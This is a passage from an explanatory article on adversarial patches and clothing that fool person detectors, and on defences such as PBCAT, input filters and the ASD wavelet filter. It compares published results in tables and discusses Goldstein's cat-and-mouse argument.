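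On Pascal VOC, free training matched PGD-10 training in about a tenth of the time, with an AP of 32.2 versus 32.4 under attack and 69.7 versus 68.9 on unaltered images. But most of this robustness came from the backbone. When Li, Chen and Hu froze it and trained only the rest of the detector, AP under attack was still 30.0. They estimate that training a robust backbone on ImageNet takes three or four times as long as training an ordinary one, unless free training is used there too, but users can download one already trained.

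### How much protection carries over to patches

These detectors had not been trained on patches. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, tested them against the patch of Thys and colleagues and against simulated clothes with the AdvTexture and AdvCaT patterns. They made each pattern with full access to the detector under test. The table gives AP for people and includes their own method, PBCAT, which adds patches to training.

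| Detector | Training | Patch of Thys and colleagues | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Small budget, ε = 4 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Small budget, ε = 4 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
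| DN-DETR | Small budget, ε = 4 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Some protection carries over to patches and clothes, but it varies by detector. Small-budget training helped Faster R-CNN against the patch and both sets of clothes. It helped DN-DETR against only the patch. It helped FCOS against the clothes but lowered its AP under the patch attack by 24 points. Part of that drop may be because the attack on the ordinary FCOS produced a patch that wasn't very effective.

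Some of the low AdvTexture scores may come from badly placed boxes rather than missed people, because AP here counts a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the person by at least half.

### Training on patches as well

PBCAT trains a detector on two kinds of perturbation at once. Every pixel of the image may change by up to 4 levels, and about half the objects also receive a square patch whose pixels may change by up to 64. The patch's side is 28% of the diagonal of the object's box, so on a box 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, the patch is about 63 pixels wide and covers about a fifth of the box. Li, Zhu and colleagues place the patch at random within the box to keep the detector from learning to find the object from the patch's position.

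PBCAT then divides each patch into 64 small squares and applies the strong perturbation only to the half with the largest average gradients, where the detector is most sensitive. Earlier patch training for classifiers tried several positions for each patch, which would take many extra passes in a photograph with a dozen objects. PBCAT computes the gradients for all the patches, the whole image and the weights in one backward pass, and replays each minibatch eight times, as in Free-8.

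Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for small-budget free training. Training DN-DETR took 48 hours, compared with 32. Li, Zhu and colleagues attribute the extra time mainly to choosing the patch positions on the CPU, so faster code could reduce it.

The slight perturbation of the whole image was essential. Faster R-CNN trained on patches alone had an AP of 35.4 against the patch of Thys and colleagues, which was no better than with ordinary training. Its AP was below 2 against the clothes, AdvTexture and AdvCaT. Adding the whole-image perturbation raised these scores to 72.8 against the patch, 24.9 against AdvTexture and 19.5 against AdvCaT. Choosing the squares by gradient then produced most of the remaining gain against the clothes.

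In a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the side length of the training patches lowered AP against AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6, even though AdvTexture covers whole garments. Li, Zhu and colleagues suspect that a large, strong patch destroys so much of the object that the detector has little left to learn from.

On the Inria photographs, PBCAT lowered clean AP only from 96.2 to 95.4. Li, Zhu and colleagues did not train any YOLO detectors, because these use custom backbones that had no robust version available. Their results therefore don't cover the family of detectors that the Maryland sweatshirts fooled best.

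### Removing the pattern before detection

Another approach is to leave the detector unchanged and try to erase the pattern from the photograph first. LGS, short for local gradients smoothing, suppresses areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. IDBD and Jedi look for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are unusually varied. SAC uses a network trained to outline patches, and NAPGuard uses one trained to draw boxes around them.

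Two related methods, FNC and APE, limit unusually strong features inside the detector. UDF surrounds the photograph with a frame optimized to make the detector harder to fool.

An attacker who knows the defence can design a pattern that it fails to flag. Patterns that cover whole garments are harder to defend against, because the suspicious area is no longer a compact square and erasing it removes most of the person. Harmless clothes can also trigger the defence. In one simulation, an undefended Faster R-CNN detected a person in randomly patterned clothes with an average precision (AP) of 88.52, but this fell to 48.46 when SAC processed the images first.

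The October 2025 study *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tested how patch size affects the FNC defence. At the usual patch size, the defended Faster R-CNN kept an AP above 53, compared with 37.3 without a defence. The researchers then made the patch 1.5 times as wide and optimized it against FNC. Against this patch, the defended detector did no better than the undefended one, even though the larger patch had no more pixels to optimize.

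### One outfit against nine defences

The same researchers tested nine defences against a patterned shirt and trousers. They used a three-dimensional model of a person to optimize the colour of every point on the clothes, and didn't require the result to look natural. They also shifted the pattern slightly during optimization to allow for different body shapes.

They made one outfit to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN, one to fool the small-budget detector of Li, Chen and Hu, and one to fool the detector with FNC. They optimized a fourth against all three models together. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle four metres from the camera. The table gives attack success rates for three of the outfits. A frame counts as a success if no person box with confidence above 0.5 overlapped the wearer by more than half.

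| Defence | Outfit made for the undefended detector | Outfit made for the adversarially trained detector | Outfit made for three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 4 | 5.47% | 76.56% | 64.84% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 98.44% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 69.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |
| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 94.53% |
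| UDF | 72.66% | 71.09% | 81.25% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 87.50% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |

The outfit made for three models fooled every defended detector in more than 64% of frames. The attack adapted to only two of the nine defences, adversarial training and FNC. The other seven failed against clothes that weren't designed to beat them, so an attack adapted to them might do better. SAC and NAPGuard gave exactly the same rates as no defence on all the outfits, which suggests that they removed little or nothing that affected detection.

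Adversarial training was the most effective defence against clothes made for an ordinary detector, limiting the attack's success rate to 5.47%. When the attacker optimized new clothes against the trained detector, the rate rose to 76.56%.

The study also shows that simulated tests can be misleading. Jedi had the highest AP of any defence against the combined outfit in simulation, but ranked fifth against the real clothes. Li, Zhu and colleagues had argued that simulated tests are enough to judge a defence, because printed patterns usually work less well than digital ones. They tested PBCAT on only four videos of real clothes, all from earlier studies. PBCAT was not among the nine defences, so the October results don't show how it would do against a combined outfit.

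### Filtering by contrast

In April 2026, several of the same researchers proposed another defence in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). They observed that adversarial patterns have stronger contrasts at several scales than randomly chosen pieces of ordinary photographs. Their filter, ASD, measures those contrasts with a wavelet transform, which separates an image into fine and coarse detail while keeping track of where the detail is.

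The filter converts the photograph to greyscale and divides it into blocks of two by two pixels. If the top row of a block has brightness $a$ and $b$ and the bottom row $c$ and $d$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the transform computes three differences:

$$D^h = \frac{b+d-a-c}{2} \qquad D^v = \frac{c+d-a-b}{2} \qquad D^d = \frac{a+d-b-c}{2}$$

The filter combines these into one measure of contrast, the square root of the sum of their squares. It averages this measure over neighbouring blocks and blurs the area if the result exceeds 0.17. For example, it blurs fine vertical stripes that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, which have a contrast of 0.2, but not stripes that alternate between 0.45 and 0.55, which have a contrast of 0.1. The filter then repeats the process on half-size and quarter-size versions of the image to catch coarser patterns.

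Coarse filtering can erase a small, distant person along with the pattern. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the detector on four versions of the photograph, from unfiltered to fully filtered, and merge the boxes. They use Li, Chen and Hu's small-budget detector, which is meant to resist the faint patterns that the filter misses.

Three attacks took the filter into account. One followed the gradient through the whole system, another also penalized contrast in the pattern, and the third limited the pattern to a narrow range of brightness. On the patch of Thys and colleagues, the strongest of the three reduced AP to 58.78 with the filter alone and 88.00 with both parts of the defense. The next table gives Faster R-CNN's AP for detecting people.

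| Defence | No attack | Patch of Thys and colleagues | Patch of Xu and colleagues | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.21 | 36.99 | 8.93 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Adversarial training | 95.96 | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| ASD filter | 96.34 | 58.78 | 60.16 | 15.86 | 4.71 |
| Both | 96.12 | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

The two parts work much better together than either does alone. Zhang and colleagues report a lead of 21.73 points over earlier defences, but they did not compare their system with PBCAT. On the three attacks both groups used, the combined system averages 70.9 and PBCAT 64.7, a lead of about six points. The full version takes 56.8 milliseconds per image instead of 22.5. A version that runs the detector only once takes 23.3 milliseconds but is nine points less robust against the patch of Thys and colleagues.

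The theory behind the combination has a gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that a change of at most ε per pixel can produce only limited contrast, and they infer that any low-contrast pattern must be a small change of the kind that adversarial training covers. The proof doesn't support that inference. A plain white shirt has no internal contrast, yet it can differ from a black one by more than 200 levels at every pixel. A pattern that changes slowly across the cloth, or one whose colours are equally bright, could therefore pass the filter and still exceed the limit used in training. The attack that penalized contrast might have found such a pattern but did not succeed, which is some reassurance.

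The simulated tests also left out the unrestricted pattern from the October study, which had reduced the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN to an AP of 5.97, far lower than AdvTexture or AdvCaT did. Zhang and colleagues' test on real clothes used old videos of garments made for an undefended detector. The full system scored 100 on both kinds of clothing, but adversarial training alone scored 99 and 100, so the videos provide almost no evidence about the filter.

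Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University worked on both of these defences, the October study, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, so one laboratory designed most of the attacks and defences compared here. Athalye and colleagues, by contrast, tested classifier defences that other people had built.

A certified defence would replace such tests with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the result by more than a stated amount. For patches, the limit is on size, and the guarantee holds whatever the patch's colours. A common method analyses many copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, so that the patch is hidden in some of them. The model must run many times, and if the patch is clothing that covers most of a person, the copies that hide it would show little of the person to detect. Goldstein and John Dickerson, who had both worked on free training, helped develop a certified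 detector in 2020, but its guarantee covers small changes spread over the image. According to Li, Zhu and colleagues, certified methods still work only for very small perturbations and make detection slow.

### Goldstein's cat-and-mouse argument

Without such a proof, an attacker can keep looking for new patterns. Goldstein made this argument in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, where he wrote as tomgoldsteincs. When someone asked why a detector's makers couldn't just add the sweater's pattern to its training data, he replied that they could, and that the pattern would then stop working, but "then you can make a different pattern". He added that adversarial training can make a detector generally resistant, but the resulting models tend to perform poorly, so surveillance organizations were unlikely to want them.

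The October study supports the main part of this argument. Adversarial training made the first outfit nearly ineffective, but a new outfit then fooled the trained detector. Because the training had not used the first outfit's pattern, the attacker overcame a general defence, which is a stronger result than Goldstein's example requires.

His point about performance applies less widely. A loss of 13 points on COCO would put off many users, but on the Inria photographs the robust versions of Faster R-CNN lost less than one point. YOLO detectors may lose more. When Zhang and colleagues trained a robust YOLOv8, they found that its usual backbone led to a severe trade-off, and even with a different backbone its clean AP on Inria was only 66.25.

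Each round of defense makes detectors harder to fool. The best outfit for the undefended detector worked 96% of the time, and the best one for the adversarially trained detector worked 77%. Clothes designed to fool both detectors and FNC worked on the trained detector 65% of the time. With PBCAT, Faster R-CNN kept an AP above 56 even against simulated patterns designed with full access to the detector. These studies did not test PBCAT or the April 2026 system against real clothes made specifically to defeat them.

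It is less clear that each round takes more work. In the October study, the researchers used the same program for every outfit, making 100 passes over 376 background pictures, and then had the cloth printed and sewn. They did not report how long this took. An attacker who has the new detector's weights can repeat the process, while the defender has to train a new model and may have to accept slower detection.

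Access to the weights may therefore matter more than computing time. Clothes made to fool an ordinary detector can work poorly on a robust one, as the 5.47% success rate shows. An attacker without the robust detector's weights could develop the clothes on a similar model, and Li, Chen and Hu have published theirs. In their tests with small perturbations, attacks transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone, so using a standard public backbone could help an attacker.

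Goldstein also argued on Reddit that attackers have an advantage because they need to find only one weakness, while a defender must fix every one. That advantage is smaller for someone trying to walk past a camera undetected, because they have to fool the detector in nearly every frame.
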